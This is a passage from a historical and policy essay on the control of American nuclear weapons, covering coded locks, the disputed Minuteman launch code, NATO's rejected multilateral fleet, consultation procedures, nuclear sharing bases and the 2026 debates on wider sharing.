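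In 1962 the Joint Chiefs made the same argument without such figures. Lemnitzer told Holifield's committee that a device engineers had hurried through could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". He said communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops to find their weapons unusable because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield took this seriously. His committee had found that the Americans at one base depended on local commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

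Wiesner had a partial reply to Lemnitzer. Any unit that could receive an order to fire could receive a number with it, so the lock in its simplest form needed only the communications that proper control already required. This is a good argument where the unit would have waited for the order. It is much weaker if commanders privately expected to fire without one once headquarters was gone. Some had grounds to expect this, because presidents had delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in case an attack killed the leaders in Washington.

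The military also resented the suggestion that it could not be trusted, a resentment that Bellovin lists alongside its fear for reliability. But there was distrust within the services too. A general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later admitted that he used to worry that Power "was not stable".

According to Bellovin, the generals were eventually persuaded because locks let them move battlefield weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The locks made each weapon safer, which let the army put weapons in more dangerous places. It is hard to say whether Europe ended up with less risk overall, since nobody knows how far forward the weapons would have gone without locks.

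### Where the locks were missing

Installation continued long after August 1964, the date in Wiesner's table. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, the American Secretary of Defense learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons there still had no coded locks, and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. The original account does not name the countries, but the description fits Greece and Turkey, which came close to war over Cyprus that year. According to Bellovin, the army and air force of one of the two apparently faced each other down over the American weapons. The story depends on a later memoir, so its details are less certain than those in the White House papers. If it is right, the danger that Holifield's inspectors described in 1960 became real in 1974, with weapons that Kennedy's order should have covered.

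It took about two more years to finish installing the locks. In 1981, nineteen years after the order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had primitive mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as an interim measure.

Missiles on American submarines went without coded locks for longer. The navy argued that there was little risk of capture at sea and that messages to a submerged boat were unreliable. It used procedures that required several keys and most of the crew, and added a use-control system to the boats only by 1997.

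The Minuteman is the most disputed case. In 2004 Blair alleged that the Air Force had installed a coded unlocking panel in its launch centres but set the code to eight zeros, because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The House Armed Services Committee asked for an explanation when the claim resurfaced in the press. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

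In reply, Blair cited the missile's technical manual of June 1973, which states that the code switches on the panel would be at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That describes peacetime, so it does not prove that zeros would have worked in war. His better evidence is the launch checklist, which had a step for a crew member to turn the enabling switch but none for entering a code. He also remembered the procedure from his own service, and said that thousands of former crew members could confirm it.

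The more important question is whether crews could unlock their missiles without a code from outside, and the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 largely settles it. The command needed to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code" (LCC stands for launch control center). From then on, the code would come from outside in the launch order. Until that year, therefore, the crews already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, whichever digits were on the panel. The Air Force's denial concerned only the zeros and did not mention this change. Blair's accusation that the Air Force had violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive was weaker, since that order concerned weapons in NATO commands and the government had left the Minuteman question open in 1963.

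The 1977 change had little to do with Kennedy and came from Strategic Air Command's wish to save money with a smaller crew force. This meant more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. According to Blair, crews had already been doing this for years, in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it. A sleeping crew member can't catch a partner's errors, so the command compensated by moving the code out of the launch centre. The military had accepted locks in Europe for a similar reason, because they made something else easier.

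Launching a Minuteman missile now requires both safeguards. The crew first enables the missile with an outside code, a step that an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. The two crew members must then cast a "launch vote" before a missile can launch.

### Helping rivals lock their weapons

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have done as much damage to American cities as an authorised one, so the United States had a reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons. Bellovin writes that it offered Moscow the technology in 1971, but Moscow declined. The Soviets preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. In the formula above, they were trying to keep ρ low by drawing the watchers from separate hierarchies, although all three ultimately answered to the same party.

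In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about whether to help other countries with nuclear locks. Washington was willing to share ideas about locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but it withheld help from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests. Hostility cannot explain the pattern, because the Soviet Union was the most dangerous rival of the three. Ding gives more weight to the technology. A government can explain the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech or a conversation without disclosing anything about a warhead. Sophisticated locks are part of the weapon's design, so engineers helping another country fit them must discuss things both sides normally keep secret, and the two sides need to trust each other first.

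Supplying locks to Pakistan also posed a legal problem. Pakistan is still a non-nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty does not specify whether supplying a lock counts as forbidden help in making weapons.

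## Why did NATO reject a jointly owned nuclear fleet and settle for consultation?

Coded locks tightened American control over the weapons in Europe while the allies there were asking for more say. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, European governments began to doubt that a president would risk American cities to defend theirs, and some wanted a deterrent that did not depend on his decision. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) reports that in February 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told Kennedy to expect eight more nuclear powers within ten years. American officials worried especially about West Germany. Their most ambitious proposal was the Multilateral Force (MLF), a nuclear fleet that the allies would own together so that none would feel the need to build its own bomb.

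### The fleet on offer

The Eisenhower administration announced the idea to NATO in December 1960, a month before it left office. Its plan, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council*, started with five submarines armed with Polaris ballistic missiles by 1963, and the allies would buy another 100 missiles. Kennedy endorsed a multilateral force in a speech in Ottawa in May 1961 and again at Nassau in December 1962, where he also promised Britain Polaris missiles for its own submarines. Two months later he switched the plan to surface ships.

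By then the fleet was to have 25 ships that looked like merchant vessels, each with eight Polaris missiles. The Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) reported that either NATO or a consortium of the contributing members would own the ships and missiles. Crews of mixed nationality would serve under NATO's supreme commander in Europe. The members would share the cost, and each of them, including the United States, could veto firing.

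Livingston Merchant, the diplomat Kennedy sent to Europe to explain the plan, estimated that eight submarines would cost $1.8 billion and 25 surface ships a little more. Each submarine would carry 16 missiles, so the submarines would cost about $14 million per missile, compared with a little over $9 million for the ships. Merchant also argued that the ships would be ready sooner and that European yards could build them. Some officials feared that allied sailors on submarines would learn about American reactors, though the head of the CIA doubted the danger was significant. Kennedy thought surface ships might be harder to find than people assumed, because searchers had just had trouble tracking the Anzoátegui, a hijacked Venezuelan freighter.

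The plan required Congress to change the law on custody of warheads, even if the United States kept its veto. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* that neither he nor the President had clearly understood this until late February 1963. The officials working on the MLF were prepared to give up the exclusive custody that Congress had defended since 1946, so long as the United States kept its veto. They wanted the United States to control the warheads only "at the summit", as every other member would, instead of posting American custodians at every level, and they thought allies would find this much more attractive. Kennedy at first preferred to leave the law alone, then appeared to accept their argument.

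### Seven nationalities on one destroyer

The US Navy tested the mixed crews on a guided-missile destroyer, the Claude V. Ricketts, from June 1964 to the end of 1965. Ten officers and 164 sailors, half the crew, were American, and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, an account on a website about the ship, describes the rules. No country could supply more than 40 per cent of any department, everyone worked in English, and sailors slept alongside the men they worked with rather than with their compatriots. The captain handled disciplinary cases with the senior officer from the offender's country. On a typical watch, an Italian officer might have charge of the bridge, with a Dutch deputy and a German at the helm.

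The mixed-manning trial went well. After five months in the Mediterranean, the ship's captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, was more convinced than before that mixed manning was "militarily feasible", The Press reported in *Mixed-Manning "Feasible"* (1965). Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, declared that the trial had achieved its aim. *In Common Cause* (Priest, 2005), the main scholarly study of the trial, agrees that it was a considerable success but finds inherent long-term disadvantages in manning a ship this way.

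The trial tested seamanship on a destroyer with an American captain, an American second-in-command and no Polaris missiles. No destroyer cruise could have shown whether seven governments could agree to fire a missile. By the time Fortson brought his ship home in July 1965, the press was already describing the fleet as shelved.

### The trouble with the veto

Kennedy had seen the difficulty two years earlier. At a White House meeting in February 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he wondered whether the MLF could have "any real attraction" unless the United States gave up its veto. He saw no justification for giving it up, and thought that doing so would acknowledge that European interests differed from American ones. Merchant suggested insisting on unanimity, which he saw as everybody giving up the veto reciprocally. But under unanimity every member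 has a veto, and none can make the force fire on its own.

A jointly owned fleet would have given each ally little extra control. An ally could already refuse to let its own pilots carry American bombs. The fleet would also have let it block 200 missiles at sea, but the United States could still have used its far larger arsenal without asking. Each additional veto would have made the fleet less useful for deterrence. If eight governments each had a 90 per cent chance of consenting to fire in some crisis, and decided independently, all eight would consent only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). Governments facing the same attack would probably agree more often than that, but one refusal would still have been enough to stop the fleet from firing.

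Without the American veto, the MLF would have spread nuclear weapons. Klaus Knorr, a nuclear strategist, proposed in 1963 that five members should decide in wartime by majority vote. Michaels points out in *No Annihilation Without Representation* that under this rule three non-nuclear members could have used nuclear weapons over the objections of the United States and Britain. NATO's Secretary General, Dirk Stikker, had suggested either weighted voting or a decision by a small group of states in 1962, but the United States accepted neither.

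American officials tried to postpone the problem by offering to reconsider the control arrangements if Europe one day united under a political authority that could decide to use nuclear weapons. This became known as the European clause. Bundy favoured making the offer, but in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* he told Kennedy in 1963 that he increasingly saw it as "a debating trick". Western Europe was nowhere near having such an authority, and the clause promised only a review, which any member could block.

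### Who wanted it

The West German government was the strongest European supporter of the fleet, and it seems to have cared more about status than about firing missiles. Kennedy's adviser Walt Rostow told him that the Germans did not trust the British, the French or the Italians, and wanted an arrangement that would keep the United States tied to them. Kennedy asked why they needed something new if they trusted the Americans so much. Rostow replied that they wanted "first-class citizenship" in the alliance, and that a part in a nuclear force would symbolise it. If Rostow was right, the West Germans had reason to value a share in the fleet even with an American veto, but the Americans could also offer them status in some other form.

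In the autumn of 1964, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard suggested, privately and then publicly, that Bonn and Washington might share nuclear weapons on their own if NATO could not agree. Johnson warned him not to pursue this. The suggestion weakened Erhard's case because it made the MLF look like a step toward a German bomb to governments that already feared one.

Other NATO members showed little enthusiasm. Bundy reported that Italian supporters mostly wanted to follow the American lead and keep up with the Germans. Greece and Turkey approved of the plan on the assumption that the United States would pay their share. The French government opposed it because it would strengthen American leadership and draw West Germany away from France. In 1958 President de Gaulle had proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct NATO's nuclear strategy together, and the Americans had turned him down.

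Some of Kennedy's advisers had expected the Soviet Union to tolerate the fleet, but it became one of the main obstacles to a non-proliferation treaty. Gromyko argued in October 1963 that the MLF stood in the way of an agreement, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between President Kennedy and Foreign Minister Gromyko* (1963). Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, explained the fear that a West German government inside the fleet would first press to replace unanimity with majority voting, which would eliminate the American veto. The fear had some basis, since Americans were themselves advertising a possible revision of the charter. In December 1964 Gromyko told the American Secretary of State that Moscow would regard the creation of an MLF "in whatever form" as a hostile act.

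The fleet also lacked support in Congress, which would have had to amend the custody law. In late 1964 Bundy told Johnson that he did not know of "one hardened supporter" in the Senate. When Merchant briefed senators the year before, they were polite but their underlying reaction was negative.

### A British rival and Johnson's retreat

British ministers disliked the ships from the beginning. In June 1964 the Conservative government proposed jointly owned land-based weapons to its allies instead. The Labour government that took office in October went further and proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF), in a plan that the Wilson Center's *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964) reproduces. Britain would contribute 64 nuclear bombers, and later its Polaris submarines, for as long as NATO existed. The United States would match the submarines with at least as many of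 its own, for a combined six or eight boats with 96 or 128 missiles. France could contribute any forces it chose.

Non-nuclear allies would take part through a smaller component with mixed crews. The British argued that a new fleet was the least desirable way to provide this component, because the alliance already had enough missiles and the ships would require money and sailors and risk incidents at sea. They suggested mixed crews for existing Minuteman missiles in the United States instead.

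The British plan defined veto rights more carefully than the MLF did. The United States, Britain and, if it joined, France would each have a veto over the whole force and over any change to its control system. Any country in the mixed-crew component could also have a veto. NATO members outside the force would have none, and the force's owners could still act if one of those members obstructed the alliance. The charter would also forbid transferring nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear country or a group of such countries, which would prevent the Europeans from taking over the force together, as Dobrynin had described. For Bonn, however, the plan made the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear members more explicit.

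The British plan was as much a way to stop the MLF as a serious alternative to it. The Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss later joked that a fleet nobody had created had "torpedoed another fleet that had not sailed". When Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, met American officials on 7 December 1964, he doubted the military value of the MLF's ships and suspected that the Germans had misunderstood how willing Washington was to drop its veto (*Memorandum of Conversation*, National Security Archive, 1964).

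Johnson had given the MLF qualified support that April and wanted an agreement by the end of the year. On 17 December, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) barred American officials from pressing for a binding agreement and stated that the President saw no need for one within the next three months. Any charter would have to require American consent to firing. Johnson also ruled out a force directed against France and any agreement with Britain that ignored German interests. He listed the chief advantages of an agreement as getting Britain out of strategic deterrence, reducing the danger of a separate German nuclear venture, and promoting collective defence, but did not include greater control for the allies.

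Alberque presents the ANF as Britain's response to this retreat, because Britain put the plan to NATO's governing council in January 1965. But Johnson's order already refers to American comments of 8 December on the British proposal, so the plan came first and probably helped him to step back. He stopped promoting the fleet without formally cancelling it, and it had too few supporters to go ahead without American backing.

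### A committee instead of a fleet

At the end of May 1965, McNamara proposed a "Special Committee" on nuclear consultation to his fellow defence ministers in Paris. Ten countries joined, including West Germany, and the committee first met that November. It split into working groups on intelligence, communications and nuclear planning. The planning group consisted of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey. At its first session in Washington in February 1966, it discussed the Soviet threat, the forces available and the likely results of a nuclear war. Some in the State Department and in Bonn still hoped for a jointly owned nuclear force, and for a while the Americans said the talks left that option open.

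That spring Johnson asked for proposals to expand nuclear planning and consultation in NATO. He told his officials to assume that no plan would include submarines with mixed crews or a surface fleet, according to the order in FAS's *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)*. In December 1966 NATO merged the working groups and established the permanent Nuclear Planning Group (NPG). France, which had left the alliance's military command earlier that year, did not join.

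The Soviet government had also protested against McNamara's committee, claiming that it would give West Germany a role in nuclear strategy, but it found a committee easier to accept than a fleet. In September 1966 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the central wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alberque, a NATO official when he wrote his account, argues that they chose this wording to leave NATO's existing arrangements intact while keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands in peacetime.

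The members' defence ministers meet in the NPG, and their ambassadors to NATO and a staff group continue the work between sessions. Ministers who had previously had to take American strategy on trust could now question it and help write policy. The main early result was the *Provisional Political Guidelines for the Initial Defensive Tactical Use of Nuclear Weapons*, which NATO adopted in 1969. The guidelines treated NATO's first use of nuclear weapons mainly as a way to signal resolve, in the hope that an attacker would stop.

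According to Michaels, the Group was responsible for peacetime planning, while consultation in a conflict would take place in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, or the Defence Planning Committee, which met without France. If the Soviet Union had attacked, the ministers who had spent years discussing nuclear use in the Group would therefore have had to decide about it in a different committee.

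### How a request would travel

At their meeting in Athens in May 1962, the allies had already received a promise of consultation, which varied with the type of attack. After a Soviet nuclear strike, the chance to consult would be "extremely limited". NATO expected consultation to take place in a large conventional attack. If the Soviets launched a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, the allies would consult in the Council before any decision to use nuclear weapons.

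These Athens Guidelines did not set out a procedure for consultation. During an exercise in 1966, someone asked General Lemnitzer, by then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, what he did with requests to release nuclear weapons. He said he put them on the Secretary General's desk, and the Secretary General handled them from there.

By the exercise WINTEX-75 in 1975, consultation followed a recognisable sequence. A major NATO commander sent the Defence Planning Committee a warning, known as a Whiskey message, to give governments time to think, and then a request to use nuclear weapons, known as a Romeo message. The Military Committee, made up of the members' senior officers, gave its views, and the Defence Planning Committee discussed the request while national capitals considered both messages. The Secretary General passed the results to the United States and Britain. The nuclear government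 then made its own decision and told the commander and the allies.

Since 1968 NATO had promised to give "special weight" to the allies most directly affected: the countries on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, those supplying the warheads, and those providing or manning the aircraft or missiles. This helped West Germany most, as the likely battlefield, but it did not amount to a veto. When Canadian and British representatives suggested letting the Council or the Defence Planning Committee block a use that the President had approved, the Americans refused, because an enemy could then paralyse NATO by cutting off a single committee. In 1969 the Americans held that they had no obligation to consult NATO, even about a formal request from the commander, until they had tentatively decided to grant it. Donald Rumsfeld, the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies in 1974 that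 consultation did not aim at "the development of a collective view".

Some allies did not want a firmer role. In the 1950s Danish officials worried that if the public knew they had influence over nuclear use, people would press them to prevent it. The West Germans wanted to be heard, but they also feared that a slow decision would prolong a war on their own soil, and that deterrence would weaken if too many governments could block nuclear use. Vague procedures suited these governments as well as the Americans, and Michaels concludes that NATO accepted the risk of chaos in war to preserve its unity in peacetime.

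The exercises give some support to that judgement. American officials complained that the messages moved slowly, and an assessment of the 1977 exercise criticised players for skipping the difficult decisions of taking 15 nations to war. Military staff often played the politicians. One participant in a 1968 exercise noticed how much effort went into teaching staff officers to make the situation sound desperate enough for leaders to say yes.

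### NATO's statement and the President's power

NATO's 2022 statement that a nuclear mission needs approval from both the Nuclear Planning Group and the US President is hard to read as a legal rule. American law gives allies no part in the President's decision. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty lets each member respond to an attack with "such action as it deems necessary", alone or with others. A 1985 US Senate report, quoted by Michaels, concluded from the phrase "time and circumstances permitting" in the Athens Guidelines that consultation was not mandatory. It added that the chain of command did not require NATO consultation before the release of nuclear weapons.

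NATO may have changed its procedures since then, but this is hard to check because most of the relevant records from the late 1980s onwards remain closed. The statement also makes sense as a description of a joint alliance mission. Allied governments would have to provide the aircraft and crews, so a president would have good reason to get their approval first. But he could order an American submarine to attack the same target without their approval.

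The allies had the most power to refuse when the Americans needed their cooperation. In the early 1980s the United States prepared to station cruise missiles in Europe on mobile launchers, and preferred to move the launchers off base before firing. The Senate report noted that the host country's authorities would have to cooperate in this, which gave them "an effective potential veto", though the Americans could have fired the missiles from inside the bases if necessary. Michaels records that Britain also had a written understanding with Washington, updated in May 1983, under which the President and the Prime Minister were to decide jointly before American forces based in Britain used nuclear weapons.

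## What did allies gain from weapons they could not fire alone?

Consultation gave NATO's non-nuclear members a voice but no power to fire an American nuclear weapon. Even so, five of them host American nuclear bombs today.

### Where the bombs are

The United States keeps the number and location of these weapons secret, so every figure is an outside estimate. The survey *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in March, estimates that about 100 B61-12 bombs are stored at six bases in five countries. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, estimates 150. The B61-12 is a guided bomb with a yield of up to 50 kilotons, and by January 2025 it had replaced the older versions in Europe.

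The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at more than 7,000 in 1971, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023). The table gives that paper's estimates for each of the six bases, alongside the units and aircraft that Alberque (2026) listed in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* in June. The Lakenheath figure comes from the Bulletin's 2026 survey.

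| Base | American unit | Aircraft based there | Estimated bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 701st Munitions Support Squadron | Belgian F-16 | 10–15 |
| Büchel, Germany | 702nd Munitions Support Squadron | German Tornado | 10–15 |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 703rd Munitions Support Squadron | Dutch F-35A | 10–15 |
| Ghedi, Italy | 704th Munitions Support Squadron | Italian Tornado | 10–15 |
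| Aviano, Italy | 31st Munitions Squadron | American F-16 | 20–30 |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 39th Weapons System Security Group | None | 20–30 |
| Lakenheath, Britain | 48th Munitions Squadron | American F-15E and F-35A | Disputed; about 20 if stocked |

The four munitions support squadrons do the job American custodians did in 1960. Their bases hold perhaps 40 to 60 bombs, so allied pilots would deliver only about half the total. At Aviano, Italy provides the airfield and Americans would fly the mission. Turkey does not let the United States base combat aircraft permanently at Incirlik, so crews would have to fly in to collect the bombs. The Bulletin's survey lists a contingency role for Turkish F-16s, whereas Alberque writes that Turkey left the mission in 1995.

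Experts also disagree about whether US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath. In *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, Alberque dates their arrival to 15–18 July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* points out that the base lacks the finished security perimeter of other nuclear bases, and that budget documents give October 2029 as the expected completion date. Britain has separately decided to buy F-35As and rejoin NATO's nuclear mission with its own pilots.

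### What each side gets

Bombs on the host's soil are supposed to make the American promise to defend it more believable. Anyone who attacked Belgium would also be attacking American airmen and nuclear weapons, so a president would find it harder to stay out. The host's officers also learn how the mission works, which makes its government better informed when it argues about policy. Washington gets airfields, aircraft and pilots, as well as allied governments that have to defend nuclear weapons to their own voters. It also hopes that a protected ally will not want its own bomb.

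Allies can take a smaller part in nuclear sharing without hosting weapons. Some provide conventional aircraft to support the nuclear mission, and they practise this each autumn in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2025 exercise involved 71 aircraft from 14 countries, including Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO in 2023 and 2024.

Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, thought that American retaliation needed only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. If he was right, the bombs could do a good deal to reassure allies while adding little to deterrence. Three statistical studies published in 2014 offer evidence on each effect separately.

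### Testing the bargain

*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) used a new dataset of foreign nuclear deployments from 1950 to 2000 to compare two ways a nuclear state can show that it is serious about defending an ally. A formal alliance ties its hands, because breaking a public commitment would harm it. Sending weapons abroad is a sunk cost, an expense a government would be less likely to take on if it were bluffing. Alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks, but stationing the weapons on the ally's territory added little. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Fuhrmann (2014) concluded that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe was "particularly weak".

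The statistics alone don't fully support that conclusion. The United States tended to send weapons where it expected trouble, which would make them look less useful than they were. Most hosts were also formal allies, so few cases show what the weapons do without an alliance. Still, the European record fits the finding. Norway, which bordered the Soviet Union, refused to house nuclear weapons in peacetime, and the Soviet Union did not attack it either.

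Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, examined what makes a threatened state acquire its own bomb. He distinguished alliances, foreign nuclear weapons and foreign troops because a protector can relieve one fear and aggravate another. A commitment reduces a state's fear of being abandoned in a war, but foreign bombs may also raise its fear of entrapment, meaning that the protector will drag it into a war it wants to avoid. A government that worries about entrapment may refuse the weapons. Reiter nevertheless found that foreign nuclear weapons made their hosts less likely to build their own.

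In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Bleek and Lorber combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and found that security guarantees significantly reduce the inclination to proliferate. The South Korean case, however, is evidence against crediting the weapons themselves. American nuclear weapons stayed there until 1991, yet the South Korean government began a secret bomb programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew a division of troops. South Korea gave up the programme under American pressure.

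The three studies reach different conclusions about whether it matters where the weapons are, partly because they measure different things. To deter an attacker, the United States needs only to show that it might respond, which it can do with a missile submarine, but an ally wants evidence that it will. The case for guarantees is stronger than the case for stationing bombs in allied countries, though even guarantees have failed to satisfy some allies. Narang observes that Britain and France built their own weapons despite the American commitment to Western Europe.

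In a dissertation using observational data and a survey experiment, Sorg found that foreign deployments reduced the sense among host-country citizens that their country needed defence, but did not necessarily make them feel better protected.

### West Germany signs the treaty

West Germany was the ally that Washington and Moscow most wanted to keep from getting the bomb, so its acceptance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good test of the bargain. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German territory, as part of the agreement that brought the country into NATO. The promise did not rule out getting them another way, and in 1957 and 1958 his government discussed joint production with France and Italy until de Gaulle ended the talks.

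Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state acquires the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. A state is willing when it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers, and its opportunity depends heavily on its strength relative to its adversaries. On this account, West Germany became more willing whenever it doubted American protection, but its opportunity was always poor because the Soviet Union could have attacked before a German bomb was ready.

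The treaty was easier for West Germany to accept because American and Soviet negotiators had worded it to leave NATO's existing arrangements alone. In return, according to Kristensen and colleagues, the Americans had assured Moscow that they would never give up their veto. West Germany could therefore sign without losing its nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles or its place in NATO's nuclear planning.

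Many West German politicians still hated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Franz Josef Strauss compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. West Germany signed in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and declared that it was counting on NATO's continued protection. It ratified the treaty in 1975.

Nuclear sharing made it easier for West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it does not explain the timing. Brandt wanted better relations with Moscow, and one of Moscow's main aims was a treaty that bound West Germany. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976 without a dual-key arrangement. The American guarantee, Soviet hostility and the change of government probably mattered more than the bombs, although Brandt would have faced more opposition at home without nuclear sharing.

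### Does sharing break the treaty?

Russia has repeatedly accused NATO of violating Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since at least 2015. China makes a similar complaint, and China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026) warns that wider sharing would raise the risk of nuclear conflict. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has called on nuclear states at the treaty's review conferences to stop sharing weapons under any security arrangement.

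The treaty bans both direct and indirect transfers. To critics, the peacetime training at bases such as Kleine Brogel looks like an indirect transfer because it prepares allies in detail to receive American bombs, and receiving them in a war would be a direct one.

NATO argues that nuclear sharing complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In peacetime, the United States keeps the bombs and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the codes that unlock them, so it has transferred nothing to the host country. For wartime, NATO relies on an interpretation that American officials gave their allies in 1967, which held that no transfer would take place unless there was a decision to go to war, and that the treaty would then no longer apply. The United States showed this interpretation to the Soviet government, which did not object, and made it public in 1968 when the treaty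 went to the Senate.

The argument is convincing for peacetime, because both drafters knew about the arrangements and chose words that left them alone, but it is much weaker for wartime. The treaty has no exception for war, and a member must give three months' notice to leave. A ban on handing over nuclear weapons would also do little if it lapsed just when a state had most reason to hand them over. The non-aligned countries have a better claim to make this objection than Russia, since they had no part in the private understanding between Washington and Moscow. No court has ruled on the question.

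Russia has also weakened its case by copying the practice. It has given Belarus Iskander missile launchers and equipped Belarusian Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, describe the arrangement as similar to NATO's and think the warheads would stay under Russian control. Satellite images show new fences, checkpoints and a rail link at a depot near Asipovichy, the most likely storage site.

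It is uncertain whether any warheads have arrived in Belarus. President Alexander Lukashenko claimed in December 2024 that the country had "dozens", but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, found no conclusive public visual evidence of them as of January 2026. Belarus also deals with Russia alone, whereas a NATO host can look for support from other allies in the Nuclear Planning Group. But Russia makes the same legal claim as the United States, that it has not transferred custody of the weapons. If that makes the Belarusian arrangement lawful, NATO's is lawful in peacetime too.

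### The 2026 talks

The bargain depends on allies believing the American promise of protection, which has become harder. CNAS's *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025) judged that the credibility of American nuclear protection was fading, and that building nuclear weapons had become a legitimate policy option in Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. In 2026 the United States said it might withdraw as many as 5,000 troops from Germany. It also cancelled a rotation of 4,000 to Poland at short notice, before President Trump announced a new deployment of 5,000 there, as The Aviationist reported.

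On 2 June the Financial Times reported that the United States was open to letting more European countries host its dual-capable aircraft, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons, and that Poland and the three Baltic states were interested. The next day the Associated Press reported that Poland and Lithuania had confirmed they were taking part in talks. *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026) reports that Poland denied any plan to host nuclear weapons. It also cites a NATO official, who said that the alliance had been reviewing its nuclear posture for years and that the review was not linked to American cuts in conventional forces.

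Alberque called the Financial Times headline clickbait because, he argued, it suggested new storage sites for bombs, while the article said an agreement on new hosts was not imminent. The newspaper had also conflated hosting bombs with hosting aircraft. Of the six countries it listed, only Italy and Britain have American nuclear-capable aircraft permanently based on their territory.

A new storage site would need an atomic cooperation agreement that goes before Congress and a stockpile agreement like those of the 1950s. If the host's own pilots were to fly the mission, the two air forces would also need a technical agreement. These technical agreements have code names, such as Pine Cone for Belgium and Toolchest for Germany. The host would also need underground vaults, which is one reason The Aviationist expected any deployment to take many years.

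Alberque thought it likelier that NATO would certify more allied F-35As to carry the bombs without storing any in the countries that own them. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have ordered 201 of these aircraft, and Britain 12. On his figures, eight other allies, including Canada, Poland and Finland, would add between 355 and 391. (His published total is higher because he counts Belgium twice.)

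The extra aircraft would make the force harder to destroy, though with about 100 bombs in Europe they would add little firepower. Alberque calculates that Russia could now eliminate all of NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft and the American bombs in Europe by striking seven air bases. If NATO spread the aircraft over many airfields early in a crisis, Russia might have to hit several hundred. The drawback is political, since every country with a dispersal airfield could become a target in a nuclear war.

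Poland's intentions remained unclear through the autumn. In late August, *Bitwa o broń jądrową dla Polski* (Kubik, 2026) described the country's entry into nuclear sharing as uncertain and reported that a deputy defence minister's remarks had caused a political uproar. On 24 October the Russian state outlet RT reported in *Este país de la OTAN aspira a albergar armas nucleares* (2026) that the Polish defence minister had said the country was moving "step by step" towards sharing and had not ruled out French protection. By early December neither NATO nor Washington had announced a new host for American bombs.

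### The French offer

In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which European partners can join French nuclear exercises and host French nuclear-capable Rafale jets. He also promised to enlarge the French arsenal. Finland became the tenth partner in September. By then a Rafale had already stayed temporarily at Nörvenich, a German air base near Cologne (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*). On 20 and 21 October British Typhoons accompanied French Rafales on a simulated nuclear mission.

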